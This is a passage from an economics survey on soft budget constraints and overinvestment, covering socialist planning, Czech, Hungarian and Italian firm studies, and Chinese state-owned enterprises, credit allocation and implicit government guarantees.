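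Kornai's theory also predicts too much capacity, but Popov attributes it to output targets rather than to firms' expectation of being rescued. The two causes can work together, since a target gives a manager a reason to ask for a new factory and a soft budget constraint removes the fear of paying for idle machines. If targets were the main cause, making Soviet firms bear their losses would have done little to reduce overinvestment while planners still rewarded output above all. Hungary dropped most such targets in 1968, but Kornai still found investment hunger there, so targets cannot be the whole explanation.

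### How much did the region invest?

Soviet investment rose from about 15 percent of output in 1950 to over 30 percent in 1985, according to Popov's figures. Vonyó and Klein argue that unreliable statistics underlie economists' long-held belief that the smaller socialist countries invested at similar rates and gained little from it. Machinery producers could raise their prices by presenting slightly altered products as major innovations, so official figures recorded higher prices as more investment.

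New estimates for Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland measure investment in construction by the supply of building materials. Until the mid-1960s, they measure investment in machinery by domestic production plus net imports. For later years, they start from an estimate of all domestic spending other than household and government consumption, then subtract military spending, research and construction, and count the remainder as machinery.

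On these estimates, the three countries mostly invested less than 25 percent of their output, even in the 1960s and 1970s, and around 20 percent or less in the 1980s. Except for a few years in the 1970s, this was well below the rate in Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain.

The new figures also change estimates of productivity growth. Vonyó and Klein calculate this by subtracting 0.4 times capital growth and 0.6 times labour growth from output growth.

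| Average annual growth in the 1980s (percent) | Czechoslovakia | Hungary | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital stock, official | 4.3 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Capital stock, revised | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Productivity, using official capital and employment | −0.9 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| Productivity, using revised capital and hours worked | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

In Hungary, output grew by 0.9 percent a year while hours worked fell by 1.6 percent, so productivity grew by 0.9 − 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 1.6, or about 1.3 percent. About three-fifths of the revision comes from the lower capital figure and the rest from counting hours instead of workers.

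Vonyó and Klein conclude that these economies slowed in the 1980s mainly because they added too little capital and labour. Oil and foreign debt had become more expensive. Governments protected consumption and social building, much as Bleaney's results would suggest, and cut investment in machinery. Vonyó and Klein do not extend this conclusion to the Soviet Union, where they accept that the state wasted abundant resources from oil and gas.

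Their results rule out one simple version of Kornai's argument, in which soft budget constraints made every planned economy invest a larger share of its output than market economies did. But investment hunger concerns how much firms ask for, while total investment depends on how much the authorities approve. In the 1980s, governments that rarely let a firm fail still cut total investment. Investment can therefore be low even when firms expect to be rescued, if the state rations the money.

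Low investment does not rule out overinvestment either. A country that invests 20 percent of its output in factories that return 2 percent may waste more than one that invests 35 percent in factories that return 10 percent. Vonyó and Klein do not measure returns, and they count cement poured into an abandoned site as investment. However, the revised productivity figures remove what had looked like strong evidence that returns on investment had collapsed.

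### Investment in the wrong industries

Even if total investment was modest, it may have been misallocated. Cokić (*Picking Winners?*, Economic History Society, 2026) draws this conclusion from investment and trade data for eight socialist countries from the 1960s to the 1980s. Most devoted 30 to 60 percent of investment to industry, above all heavy industry, regardless of their natural advantages. When a country raised its investment relative to its capital stock, its exports grew after two or three years, but the effect then faded.

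More detailed data from Yugoslavia show that the relationship between investment and later exports varied widely by industry. Investment in chemicals and machinery was followed by higher exports five years later, while investment in food, fuels and most other manufactured goods was followed by lower exports. Cokić infers that Yugoslavia invested too little in the first group and too much in the second. An industry's exports also tended to fall when investment rose in other industries, perhaps because those industries took its skilled workers and imported materials.

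Exports are an incomplete measure of returns, since a mine that replaces imported coal can be valuable without exporting anything. Cokić also describes the problem as misallocation rather than excessive investment, but the two overlap. Building a food factory that returns less than it costs is overinvestment, even if a chemical plant elsewhere lacks funding and the country as a whole invests too little.

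This result fits the earlier argument that soft budget constraints let poor projects crowd out good ones. It fits equally well with Cokić's suggestion that planners favoured food and fuel because they feared being cut off from imports in a war. National and industry totals cannot distinguish between these explanations because they combine firms that expected a rescue with firms that did not.

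## Tests on firm data from Czechia, Hungary and Italy

Data on individual firms can help separate these explanations if researchers can tell which firms expected a rescue. Accounts don't record what managers expected, so economists infer it from the help firms received or from how they invested. The studies below cover the Czech Republic and Hungary in the 1990s, after central planning ended, and Italy from 1977 to 1993, where state firms competed with private ones in a market economy.

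### Measuring softness

Economists have used several signs of a soft budget constraint, but each can also appear in a firm whose constraint is hard.

| Sign | Why it may indicate softness | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies | The state pays part of the firm's costs | The money may pay for an agreed public service |
| Unpaid taxes | The tax office lets a failing firm keep money it owes | The firm may be disputing the bill |
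| Bad loans | Banks lend to firms that cannot repay | Careful banks also misjudge borrowers, especially before a recession |
| Overdue bills | Suppliers keep a failing firm going | Sound firms often pay late too |
| Survey answers | Managers say they would expect help | Managers may not want to admit it |
| Survival of loss-makers | Someone covers the losses | The firm may be living on savings after a bad year |

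Surveys come closest to Kornai's definition because they ask about expectations. The other signs mostly record past help or current debts.

A government can also cut subsidies while tolerating unpaid taxes and bad loans, as happened in Eastern Europe. Lízal and Svejnar (2002), in *Investment, Credit Rationing, and the Soft Budget Constraint*, report that direct subsidies to firms fell from 25 percent of GDP in 1989 to 5 percent in 1992 in the Czech and Slovak republics, from 12 to 5 percent in Poland and from 11 to 3 percent in Hungary. But the new commercial banks kept lending to poorly performing state firms and large privatized ones, and all these countries later had banking crises. Lízal and Svejnar also cite Schaffer's estimate that unpaid taxes amounted to a further subsidy of 1 to 2 percent of GDP in the early 1990s.

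Italy's government supported its state holding companies largely through grants of new capital called "endowment funds". According to figures in Bertero and Rondi's *Does debt discipline state-owned firms?* (1997), these grants fell by about two-thirds between 1984 and 1986, from $2.9 billion to $0.9 billion. Total assistance fell by only about a fifth, because the holding companies borrowed more from the European Investment Bank and issued bonds with a government guarantee. Total assistance then fell from $2.6 billion to $0.9 billion in 1987.

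In a 1998 article, Schaffer asked whether firms in the transition economies, the countries moving from planning to markets, had soft budget constraints. He doubted that overdue bills between firms were a sign of softness, since late payment is also common in established market economies and a supplier can stop delivering to a customer who doesn't pay. He found unpaid taxes more convincing because governments often let failing firms build up tax debts. If he was right, the huge volume of unpaid bills that Kornai recorded in Hungary in 1991 is weaker evidence of softness than it appears.

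### Linking investment to profit

Economists also look for softness in how firms invest. Kornai and Matits did this when they compared Hungarian firms' profits with their later investment and found almost no relationship. Later studies estimate equations that, in simplified form, look like this:

I/K = a + b(Y/K) + c(P/K).

Here I is a firm's investment, K is its capital stock, Y is its output and P is its profit or cash flow, usually including values from earlier periods. In the Italian studies, cash flow is what remains of a firm's income after materials, wages, interest and taxes. The equation includes output because a firm with more customers needs more machines, whether its budget constraint is hard or soft. The coefficient c measures how much more a firm invests when it has earned more. If c is 0.05, a firm that earns an extra 10 for every 100 of capital invests an extra 0.5.

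Suppose two firms have equally good projects, but one made a profit last year and the other made a loss. If banks can judge the projects accurately, they will finance both, and past profit will make no difference to investment. Past profit will also make no difference if banks lend to everyone without looking at the projects. The first case is a well-functioning credit market and the second is a soft budget constraint, but c is zero in both. Positive and negative values of c are just as ambiguous.

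| Effect of profit on investment | With a hard constraint | With a soft constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Firms cannot borrow enough and rely on their own earnings, or high profits signal good prospects | Managers spend spare cash on expansion because they don't fear losses |
| None | Lenders finance any worthwhile project | Lenders finance firms whether or not their projects are worthwhile |
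| Negative | New firms invest heavily before they earn anything | The state or its banks direct money to loss-makers |

The Czech and Italian studies interpret the coefficient in opposite ways. Lízal and Svejnar take a positive coefficient as a sign that firms are short of credit, and a zero or negative one as a sign of a soft constraint. Bertero and Rondi (2000), in *Investment, Cash Flow and Managerial Discretion in State-Owned Firms*, take a positive coefficient in state firms as a sign of a soft constraint, and its disappearance as a sign that the constraint has hardened. Both interpretations can be right, but each needs other evidence on who financed the firms and on what terms.

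### Czech firms in 1992–98

Lízal and Svejnar used more than 83,500 quarterly observations on about 4,000 medium and large industrial firms. The data cover firms with more than 25 employees in most years, but only firms with at least 100 employees in 1995 and 1996. Czech firms depended almost entirely on banks for outside finance. The banks had little ability to judge projects, and the government and old business contacts pressed them to keep lending to existing clients.

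The Czech data are mixed on whether new private firms invested heavily during the transition while state firms did not, as many economists believed and a smaller Polish survey had found. Joint-stock companies were generally larger than limited-liability companies.

| Average quarterly investment, 1992–98 | Percent of output | Thousand crowns per worker | Percent of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign joint-stock companies | 22.2 | 47.7 | 6.1 |
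| State joint-stock companies | 15.6 | 17.9 | 2.4 |
| Private joint-stock companies | 12.9 | 24.4 | 5.0 |
| Private limited-liability companies | 9.2 | 11.5 | 13.6 |
| Cooperatives | 7.3 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

State joint-stock companies invested more than private ones relative to output, but less per worker and relative to capital. The ratio to capital probably understates their investment, because state firms may have kept obsolete machines in their accounts at the old values. Older state enterprises that had not become companies invested little in most years. Lízal and Svejnar conclude that private firms did not generally invest more than state firms.

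Investment still peaked in the last quarter of each year, as it had in the planned economy, when managers hurried to spend their allocations before the year ended. In 1996, firms invested more than twice as much per worker in the fourth quarter as in the first.

Over the whole period, profit had a positive effect on investment in cooperatives (0.052) and private limited-liability companies (0.051). Lízal and Svejnar infer that these mostly small firms could not borrow as much as they wanted. Profit had no clear effect in private joint-stock companies or the older state enterprises, which fits a soft budget constraint. But the effect was also positive in state joint-stock companies (0.063), which by the same reasoning suggests that their constraint was hard.

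Separate estimates for each year complicate this result. The table gives the effect of profit on investment where it is statistically significant at the 10 percent level.

| | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State joint-stock companies | −0.11 | unclear | 0.08 | −0.19 | unclear | unclear |
| Older state enterprises | −0.15 | unclear | unclear | −0.46 | unclear | 0.69 |
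| Mixed-ownership joint-stock companies | unclear | −0.38 | 1.16 | −0.27 | unclear | 0.06 |
| Private joint-stock companies | unclear | unclear | unclear | 0.97 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Cooperatives | 0.15 | unclear | 0.16 | unclear | 0.25 | 0.14 |

In 1993 and 1996, less profitable state firms invested more than more profitable ones with similar output. Lízal and Svejnar regard this as a strong form of soft budget constraint. They suggest that banks became stricter during the boom of 1995 and relaxed again in 1996, partly under political pressure.

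Chance is unlikely to explain the changes from year to year. The full results contain 54 estimates, one for each of nine types of firm in each of six years. About five would be significant at the 10 percent level by chance, but 27 were. However, the estimates vary so much that the explanation for any one of them is uncertain.

As the state sold firms, more than 150 moved from state or mixed ownership into the private joint-stock group between 1996 and 1997, and the effect of profit on investment in that group changed from strongly positive to negative. Lízal and Svejnar think the new entrants probably kept their soft budget constraints. This fits Lin's argument that privatization alone does not harden a budget constraint, although Lízal and Svejnar did not measure whether these firms still carried policy burdens.

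The effect was most negative for small businesses owned by individuals, at −0.81 over the whole period. Lízal and Svejnar attribute this to start-ups, which invest before they make a profit, rather than to soft constraints. The explanation is sensible, but it means that the interpretation of a negative effect depends heavily on what else we know about a firm. An old state firm that borrows to replace worthless machinery may also invest while making losses, and some of these projects could be worthwhile.

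Lízal and Svejnar also compared loss-making and profitable firms directly, without the equation. In every year, the two groups invested about the same amount relative to capital, output or employment. The same was true when the authors added up each firm's profits and investment over six years. Investment was 6 percent of output even at firms whose cumulative losses exceeded the value of their capital, compared with 8 percent at firms whose cumulative profits exceeded it.

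This is good evidence that losses did not stop firms from investing. The comparison of extreme cases adds little, however, because the reported standard errors were as large as the averages, so the test could easily miss a large difference between the two groups.

Czech banks' losses make a soft budget constraint more plausible than a well-functioning credit market. In 1999, 32 percent of their loans were substandard. The central bank's governor put the public cost of repairing the banks at more than 250 billion crowns, or 14 percent of annual GDP, excluding one large failed bank that might cost another 10 percent. Losses on this scale suggest that many of the banks had lent carelessly, although even careful lenders can lose money in a recession.

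Credit was scarce mainly for cooperatives and smaller private firms, while other firms could borrow easily. Lízal and Svejnar therefore reject some economists' view that a general credit crunch was the overall explanation for the fall in investment and output in the early 1990s. A bank that keeps lending to a large loss-maker may have less to lend to a small firm with a better project, as in the earlier example of poor projects crowding out good ones.

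Despite their easy credit, most firms used the money in ways consistent with maximizing profit. Firms with more output relative to their capital invested more, as standard models predict. This pattern held for three of the nine types of firm in 1993 and eight in 1998. A more elaborate model, in which firms plan ahead and find it costly to change their capital quickly, also fitted the data.

But profit maximization does not rule out overinvestment. The finance company in Krugman's example maximizes its owner's profit by gambling with money that someone else will lose. A Czech firm with a lenient bank could do the same. The test is also fairly easy to pass, since a manager who only wants a bigger firm would build more when demand is high too.

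The study does not measure the returns on the investments, so it cannot show directly how much money firms wasted. National figures are suggestive but inconclusive. Czech investment reached 38 percent of GDP in 1996, and the economy then shrank for three years. Hungary invested about 20 percent of GDP and grew by more than 4 percent a year over the same three years. But Slovakia invested 44 percent of GDP in 1997 and grew by 6 percent that year.

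### Large and small firms in Hungary

A rescuer may treat small state firms more harshly than large ones. In *Investment decisions and the soft budget constraint*, Colombo and Stanca (2006) studied a large panel of Hungarian manufacturing firms from 1989 to 1999, when the country introduced major financial reforms.

After the reforms, small state firms' investment became more sensitive to their financial condition. Large state firms' investment did not, and Colombo and Stanca conclude that these firms kept their soft budget constraints. Budget constraints hardened for private Hungarian firms, especially small ones. For foreign-owned firms, the reforms mainly made it easier for lenders to judge borrowers.

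The difference between large and small state firms fits "too big to fail". But size also mattered among private firms, which suggests that expected rescue was not the only reason for the difference. Large firms can often borrow more easily because they have more collateral and more than one line of business. To isolate the effect of expected rescue, we would need to know whether the gap between large and small firms was wider among state firms than among private ones.

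By contrast, Perotti and Vesnaver found in *Enterprise Finance and Investment in Listed Hungarian Firms* (2004) that even the relatively well-known firms on the Hungarian stock exchange had trouble financing their investment between 1992 and 1998. State ownership did not ease the problem, and larger firms appeared no less constrained than smaller ones. Existing debt could also hold back investment, which suggests that these firms had hard budget constraints.

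Both studies may be right, because they cover different firms. A listed firm has to publish its accounts and persuade outside investors to buy its shares, and a government is unlikely to list the loss-making firms with the least chance of recovery. Large unlisted state firms could therefore have kept soft budget constraints while listed ones did not. If so, ownership and size are not enough to predict which firms a state will rescue.

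### Italian state firms before and after 1987

Italy provides a comparison over time. Its state holding companies, the largest of which was IRI, owned manufacturers that mostly competed with private firms. In the 1970s, political parties gained influence over these manufacturers, including over where they built new plants and who became senior managers. By tradition, the Christian Democrats "controlled" IRI and the Socialists "controlled" the energy group ENI.

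Under a 1977 law, state firms estimated the cost of their non-commercial duties, and the Treasury paid them that amount. In principle, this would have separated the cost of policy burdens from the cost of bad management. But the firms could exaggerate their estimates, and Bertero and Rondi report that the procedure invited abuse.

Bertero and Rondi place the change from soft to hard budget constraints in 1987, when support for the holding companies collapsed under European pressure to reduce deficits and state aid. Endowment funds fell from 1.08 percent of GDP in 1983 to 0.09 percent. Restructuring plans also began to include closing plants and dismissing managers.

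The investment study covers 150 state firms and 1,168 private ones from 1977 to 1993, although its equations use data only from 1981 onward. The equations include forecasts of demand, based on later growth in each industry's output, so that the estimated effect of cash flow does not just reflect good prospects.

| Italian state firms | Soft period (to 1987) | Hard period (1988–93) |
|---|---|---|
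| Effect of cash flow on investment | 0.077 | −0.081 |
| Median investment, percent of capital | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Investment exceeded by the top quarter of firms, percent of capital | 14.3 | 13.2 |
| Median cash flow, percent of capital | 2.1 | 4.5 |

In the soft period, state firms invested about 0.8 more for every extra 10 of cash flow, with both measured per 100 of capital. In the hard period, Bertero and Rondi could not distinguish the effect from zero. Among private firms, the effect was small and positive in both periods, but clearly different from zero only in the hard period.

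A positive effect of cash flow on investment often means that a firm is short of credit. Bertero and Rondi reject this explanation for the period of soft budget constraints because state firms could then count on grants and loans. They argue instead that managers with little supervision spent spare cash on expansion, often to please politicians. A later version of the study, *Does a Switch of Budget Regimes Constrain Managerial Discretion?*, concludes that harder constraints took away managers' freedom to build empires and invest wastefully.

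The statistical evidence for a change is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The difference between the two periods is 1.6 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of about two. The true effect in the hard period could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.27 and 0.10, a range that includes the soft-period estimate of 0.077. Bertero and Rondi obtained similar results with several other investment models, so the finding is less likely to depend on one particular equation. But these models use largely the same firms and years, so they are not independent confirmation.

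State firms' investment did not clearly fall after 1987. The median investment rate rose slightly, while the 25th and 75th percentiles fell slightly. The clearest change was during recessions. In the 1981–82 recession, a quarter of state firms invested more than 19.7 percent of their capital, but in the 1990–93 recession, the top quarter invested more than 13.3 percent. This could mean that politicians could no longer order wasteful projects to win votes, or that the state stopped using its firms to support employment in bad times, though such support may have been reasonable.

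The sample also shrank, from 79 state firms in 1987 to 35 in 1993. If the government sold or closed the worst investors first, the remaining firms would look more disciplined even if none had changed its behaviour.

The choice of 1987 is reasonable but not exact. State firms paid less than private firms for bank loans until 1988 and did not pay more until 1991, so banks may have been slower than the Treasury to withdraw their support. Debts to suppliers rose from 40 to 54 percent of state firms' debts after 1987. Suppliers may have replaced some of the state's support, but private firms relied on suppliers just as much, so the rise may have been a return to normal.

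### Evidence on efficiency

In a 1997 study of the same 1,318 firms, Bertero and Rondi found a clearer change in how state firms responded to debt. They examined productivity and employment rather than investment. Debt should discipline managers only if they fear bankruptcy.

The results are largely what we would expect if managers began to fear bankruptcy after 1987. If a state firm's debt-to-assets ratio rose by 10 percentage points, its productivity two years later would be about 0.5 percent lower in the soft period but about 1.3 percent higher in the hard period. Its employment would be about 0.4 percent lower in the soft period and 1.3 percent lower in the hard one. If the estimates for the two periods are independent, the differences between periods in both productivity and employment are about four times their standard errors, so this evidence is considerably stronger than the evidence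 on investment.

State firms with persistently high debts did not fit the pattern. They had slower productivity growth after 1987, although the threat of bankruptcy should have been strongest for them. Bertero and Rondi suggest that these firms were "lost causes" that could no longer recover. That is possible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result and did not test it separately.

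A firm can become more productive while still overinvesting. A steelmaker, for example, can dismiss surplus workers and run its existing furnaces better while building an unneeded one. The investment and efficiency results support each other only if the same fear of failure caused both.

Most of the wider evidence from the transition economies also concerns efficiency. In a 2002 survey, the economists Simeon Djankov and Peter Murrell combined the results of earlier studies and found that harder budget constraints generally went with more restructuring. Restructuring here mostly means improvements in measures such as productivity and sales, so the finding is little evidence of whether firms overinvested.

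Cause and effect are also hard to separate in this kind of evidence. Governments tend to help firms that are already doing badly, so firms with state support will look inefficient even if the support did them no harm. A convincing test needs budget constraints to harden for reasons unrelated to the firms' performance. European pressure on the Italian government nearly meets this condition, but the losses of state firms had helped to make the old policy unaffordable.

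## State-owned enterprises in China

China comes closer to providing such a test. Until 2015, no state-owned enterprise had defaulted on a bond in the country's domestic market, and investors widely assumed that the government would not allow it. When one defaulted, investors had to reconsider how safe the others were, including firms whose finances had not changed.

China also has the world's largest state sector. According to Xinhua's *China's SOEs see healthy growth in 2021-2025 period* (2026), the total assets of firms under the state's asset regulators grew by an average of 10.5 percent a year from 2021, reaching 387 trillion yuan (about $55 trillion) by 2025. In the first 11 months of 2025, firms supervised by local governments invested 5.3 trillion yuan in fixed assets such as buildings and machines. Their value added, roughly sales minus purchased materials and services, was 6.9 trillion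 yuan. Value added also has to cover wages and taxes, so these firms probably paid for much of their investment with outside money. Such funding is compatible with a hard budget constraint if lenders expect the firms themselves to repay.

### Why asset growth is weak evidence

Assets can grow by 10.5 percent a year without any overinvestment. A firm that borrows 10 billion yuan and leaves it in the bank adds 10 billion yuan to its assets without building anything. Even when a firm spends the money on new factories, its total assets don't show how much those factories earn.

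State assets also grow when governments buy into existing companies. As Rosen, Jordan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fire Sale*, the Ministry of Finance counts a firm as state-owned if the state is its largest shareholder, even if the state holds less than half the shares. Suppose a city government buys 35 percent of a private battery maker with assets of 10 billion yuan and becomes its largest shareholder. The whole company now counts as state-owned, although the purchase has not added any battery factories.

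Such purchases have been common. The ministry counted about 104,000 local state firms in 2013 and 222,000 in 2022, and Rosen and colleagues attribute part of the increase to local governments' growing use of minority stakes. They also show that, over the same period, state firms' net assets (assets minus debts) grew more than fivefold in social services, from 10.1 trillion to 57.9 trillion yuan, and in real estate, from 3.9 trillion to 21.6 trillion, but less than doubled in industry, from 24.8 trillion to 46.5 trillion. Most research on Chinese state firms covers industry, so the sectors where state assets have grown fastest are the least studied.

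To find overinvestment, we need to know what the assets earn and whether firms would have bought them without expecting support.

### Losses in the early reform period

From the late 1980s, state firms' wages and equipment spending grew faster than their output almost every year. *Causes of the Soft Budget Constraint* (Li and Liang, 1998) used data on Chinese enterprises in the reform period to test three explanations for this kind of behaviour: politicians may want surplus jobs, creditors may be unable to recognize bad projects or commit to stopping them, and insiders may use their control of a firm to pay themselves too much.

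Among loss-making firms, non-production staff, investments with below-average returns, and excessive bonuses each added significantly to losses. This is partly arithmetic, because any unnecessary expense lowers profit. More revealingly, Li and Liang found no evidence that firms responded to losses by cutting back on any of the three, which a hard budget constraint would have forced managers to do.

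*Rethinking China's State-Owned Enterprises* (Huang, 2014) reports that about 40 percent of industrial state firms were losing money by the late 1990s. Between 1995 and 2001 the government sold, merged or bankrupted tens of thousands of smaller firms and kept the large ones in sectors such as energy and telecommunications. By 2014 the share of loss-makers had halved. Studies of later years therefore cover a different group of firms, mostly large ones that the state chose to keep.

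From 2002 to 2004, Chinese state firms still had significantly lower returns to capital than domestic private or foreign-owned firms, even after adjusting for industry, location and size. The economists David Dollar and Shang-Jin Wei reported this in a 2007 paper that used a survey of 12,400 firms in 120 cities.

### Low sales on large assets

Huang reports that after the 2008 financial crisis, private firms' profits rose to 11 percent of their assets while those of state firms fell to about 5 percent. To find out why, Huang splits the return on assets into two parts:

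profit / assets = (profit / sales) × (sales / assets).

The first part is the profit margin and the second is asset turnover. State firms' margins were about the same as private firms', so nearly all the difference in returns came from turnover. For example, if both kinds of firm earn 6 yuan on every 100 yuan of sales, a return of 11 percent requires sales of 183 yuan for every 100 yuan of assets, while a return of 5 percent requires only 83 yuan.

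Figures for 2019 show the same pattern. Qi, Li and He (2024), in *Riding out the Storm*, a defence of Chinese state firms, report that these firms held 40 percent of industrial assets but made 23 percent of sales and 26 percent of profits. Their sales per yuan of assets were therefore 45 percent of other firms' (23/40 divided by 77/60). Their profit margins were about 18 percent higher (26/23 divided by 74/77), but their return on assets was just over half as high.

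We would expect firms that have built too much to have low asset turnover, whereas overstaffing or wasted materials would mainly lower their margins. But idle factories should lower margins too, since a firm has to write off its machines and pay interest on its loans however little it sells. Something must have kept state firms' margins up, perhaps cheap loans or the monopoly positions that Huang mentions.

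Industries also differ in how much capital they need. A power company has far more assets per yuan of sales than a clothing maker, and state firms are common in power generation and rare in clothing. National averages can't show how much of the gap comes from this difference in industry mix, so we need to compare firms in the same industry.

### Listed firms, 2002–19

*Resource Misallocation Among Listed Firms in China* (Jurzyk and Ruane, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, makes this comparison for 3,703 companies listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges. A company counts as state-owned if its main shareholder is a government agency or another state firm, and as private if the state owns no shares. The table compares state firms with private firms in the same industry and year.

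| Measure | Listed state firms compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Value added per yuan of fixed assets | 40% lower |
| Value added per worker | 6% lower (not statistically clear) |
| Fixed assets per worker | 57% higher |
| Productivity of capital and labour combined | 27% lower |
| Net profit as a share of sales | 3.6 percentage points lower |
| Net profit as a share of assets | 2.9 percentage points lower |

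(Jurzyk and Ruane give the gap in capital productivity as 51 percent, but that is a difference in logarithms, which corresponds to an ordinary gap of about 40 percent. The table converts their other logarithmic figures in the same way.)

Workers in state firms had 57 percent more equipment and buildings than workers in private firms but produced no more. Jurzyk and Ruane attribute an average of 47 percent of the cost of production to capital. At that share, the extra capital should have raised output per worker by about 24 percent (1.57 to the power 0.47).

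Listed state firms had lower profit margins than private firms in the same industry, and their capital was less productive. The lower margins partly contradict Huang. State firms as a whole may have had margins as high as those of private firms because many of them operate in high-margin industries.

Whether a firm is overinvesting depends on what its last yuan of investment earns, but these figures are averages. A firm with an unproductive old plant could have a low average and still have an excellent new project. Jurzyk and Ruane assume that gaps in average productivity reflect gaps in marginal productivity. They acknowledge that their estimate of the resulting waste is an upper bound if state firms simply use more capital-intensive methods.

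On that assumption, closing the productivity gap within each industry would have raised listed firms' combined productivity by 5.8 percent in 2019. Giving state and private firms the same capital per worker as well would have brought the gain to 7.5 percent. Listed firms produced only 6 percent of China's GDP, so even the larger gain equals less than half a percent of GDP. The gain for the whole economy could be much larger, because most state firms are unlisted and governments probably listed their better ones.

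Cheap credit may explain much of the gap in capital productivity between state and private firms. In 2018 and 2019, the only years with data, listed state firms paid 0.43 percentage points less interest on their liabilities than private firms with similar debts. That difference is almost a quarter of the average rate of 1.94 percent, which is low because liabilities include unpaid bills and other debts that bear little or no interest. Jurzyk and Ruane calculate that the difference could account for half the gap in capital productivity.

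Suppose private firms borrow at 6 percent and state firms at 4.5 percent. A private firm stops investing when its next project would return less than 6 percent, while a state firm keeps investing until its next project would return less than 4.5 percent. If 6 percent is the true cost of capital, every project that returns between 4.5 and 6 percent is overinvestment. The low interest rate makes these projects profitable for the state firm, so its manager can overinvest without being ambitious, careless or even aware of any guarantee.

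### Lending after the 2008 crisis

State firms may borrow cheaply because lenders expect the government to rescue them. This expectation should matter most in a recession, when firms without a rescuer are more likely to fail.

Suppose a bank can lend 100 to a private firm at 6 percent or to a state firm at 5 percent, and loses half the loan if a borrower fails. In normal times, 1 percent of private borrowers fail, so the bank expects to earn 5.5 on the private loan (6 − 0.5). In a recession, 8 percent fail, and it expects to earn only 2 (6 − 4). If the state firm is certain to be rescued, the bank earns 5 on that loan in both cases. It therefore prefers to lend to the private firm in normal times and to the state firm in a recession, regardless of which has the better project.

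The Chinese government launched a large stimulus programme in late 2008 as the world economy slumped. In *Credit Allocation Under Economic Stimulus*, Cong, Gao and colleagues (2019) matched confidential loan records from the 19 largest Chinese banks with data on manufacturing firms. They found that the new credit of 2009 and 2010 went disproportionately to state firms and to firms whose capital was less productive. Before 2008, capital had been moving towards private firms, and the stimulus reversed this. They attribute the reversal to implicit government guarantees, which become more important in recessions. In a summary of the research, *Credit Expansion and Allocation Dynamics under Economic Stimulus* (2017), Cong and Ponticelli report that the new credit increased borrowing, investment and employment, so firms were not just rolling over old debts.

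Records from one large state-owned bank provide similar evidence. In *Policy Distortion in Credit Allocation*, Ho, Li and colleagues found that after the stimulus announcement, the bank cut interest rates significantly more for state firms than for comparable private ones, even though the state firms were riskier borrowers.

*Impacts of Monetary Stimulus on Credit Allocation and the Macroeconomy* reports that manufacturing received only 23 percent of new bank loans in 2008, so Cong and colleagues' results leave out most lending. *Monetary Stimulus Amidst the Infrastructure Investment Spree* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2020) used data on loans to all sectors and found that government infrastructure investment strengthened the effect of easier monetary policy on loans to state firms and weakened it for loans to private firms.

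This suggests a second reason for the banks' preference. If the government wants roads and railways and hires state firms to build them, banks will lend to those firms even when nobody expects a rescue. Both explanations are plausible for 2009, and the loan records don't show how much each contributed.

Huang argues that state firms have low asset turnover because the stimulus encouraged them to build capacity that was still redundant five years later. But among listed firms, the productivity gap between state and private firms was close to zero in 2002 and already wide by 2008. It then stayed about the same until 2016 and narrowed slightly by 2019. The stimulus therefore can't have created the gap, although it may have kept it from closing. The gap opened partly because many highly productive private firms joined the stock exchanges, not only because state firms got worse.

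### Roads, railways and new party secretaries

Much Chinese state investment goes into infrastructure, where profits are a poor measure of success. A road can be worthwhile without earning anything if it saves drivers enough time. In *Does infrastructure investment lead to economic growth or economic fragility?* (2016), Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues therefore compared benefits with costs for 74 road and 21 rail projects built in China between 1984 and 2008. They concluded that the typical project did not deliver a positive return after allowing for risk.

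Ansar and colleagues also compared China's record with that of 806 transport projects in rich democracies and found it no better. This weakens the case for blaming specifically Chinese institutions. Project promoters in many countries understate costs and exaggerate benefits to win approval, as Hungarian firms did. Private companies also often misjudge large investments, as Ansar and colleagues note. The planners may not have foreseen these results, but they should expect them if projects disappoint so regularly.

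Local politicians can also pressure state firms to invest. Chen (2025), in *The Effect of Political Turnover on Over-Investment in State-owned Firms*, combined more than 300,000 annual observations of firms with the appointment dates of Communist Party secretaries in Chinese cities from 1998 to 2020. Chen estimated an optimal investment rate for each firm and counted anything above it as overinvestment. In the year after a city got a new secretary, the excessive investment rate of its state firms rose by 1 percent, while the effect on other firms was limited.

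After 2012 the effect on state firms was no longer statistically significant. Chen attributes this to the central government starting to put less weight on economic growth when it judged local officials. If so, officials' careers influenced investment separately from any expectation of rescue. The result depends on how well Chen estimated the optimal rate, and it would not include overinvestment that stays at the same level whoever is in charge.

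### Implicit guarantees

An implicit guarantee is a rescue that lenders expect although nobody has promised it. Its effect on interest rates follows from the same reasoning as Kornai's probability of rescue. Let d be the chance that a firm cannot repay, l the share of the loan that lenders then lose, and s the chance that the government pays instead. To break even, lenders must charge roughly this much more than they would charge a perfectly safe borrower:

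extra interest = d × l × (1 − s).

If the probability of default, d, is 4 percent and lenders lose half the loan in a default (l is a half), a firm without a guarantee pays 2 percentage points of extra interest, while a firm with a 90 percent chance of rescue pays 0.2 points.

If a private firm and a state firm have the same d and l, their interest rates should differ by d × l × s, which makes the gap a possible measure of the guarantee. Geng and Pan (2019), in *The SOE Premium and Government Support in China's Credit Market*, measured this gap for bonds with the same credit rating. The gap was stable at around 0.2 percentage points until the second quarter of 2018, when the government was tightening credit, and then rose to well over 1 point.

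Tight credit can make a guarantee more valuable even if investors are no more confident of a rescue. Suppose the chance of rescue, s, stays at 0.9 and the share of a loan lost in default, l, stays at a half, while the chance that a firm cannot repay rises from 0.5 to 2.5 percent. The gap in borrowing costs between private and state firms then grows fivefold, from about 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Private firms pay the full price of the extra risk, while state firms pay a tenth of it, so capital moves towards state firms when it is scarce.

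### The first default by a state firm

In April 2015 Baoding Tianwei, a state-owned maker of electrical equipment, missed a bond payment. Rating agencies and other market participants took this as a sign that the government was reducing or removing its guarantee, according to *Trade Credit and Implicit Government Guarantee*.

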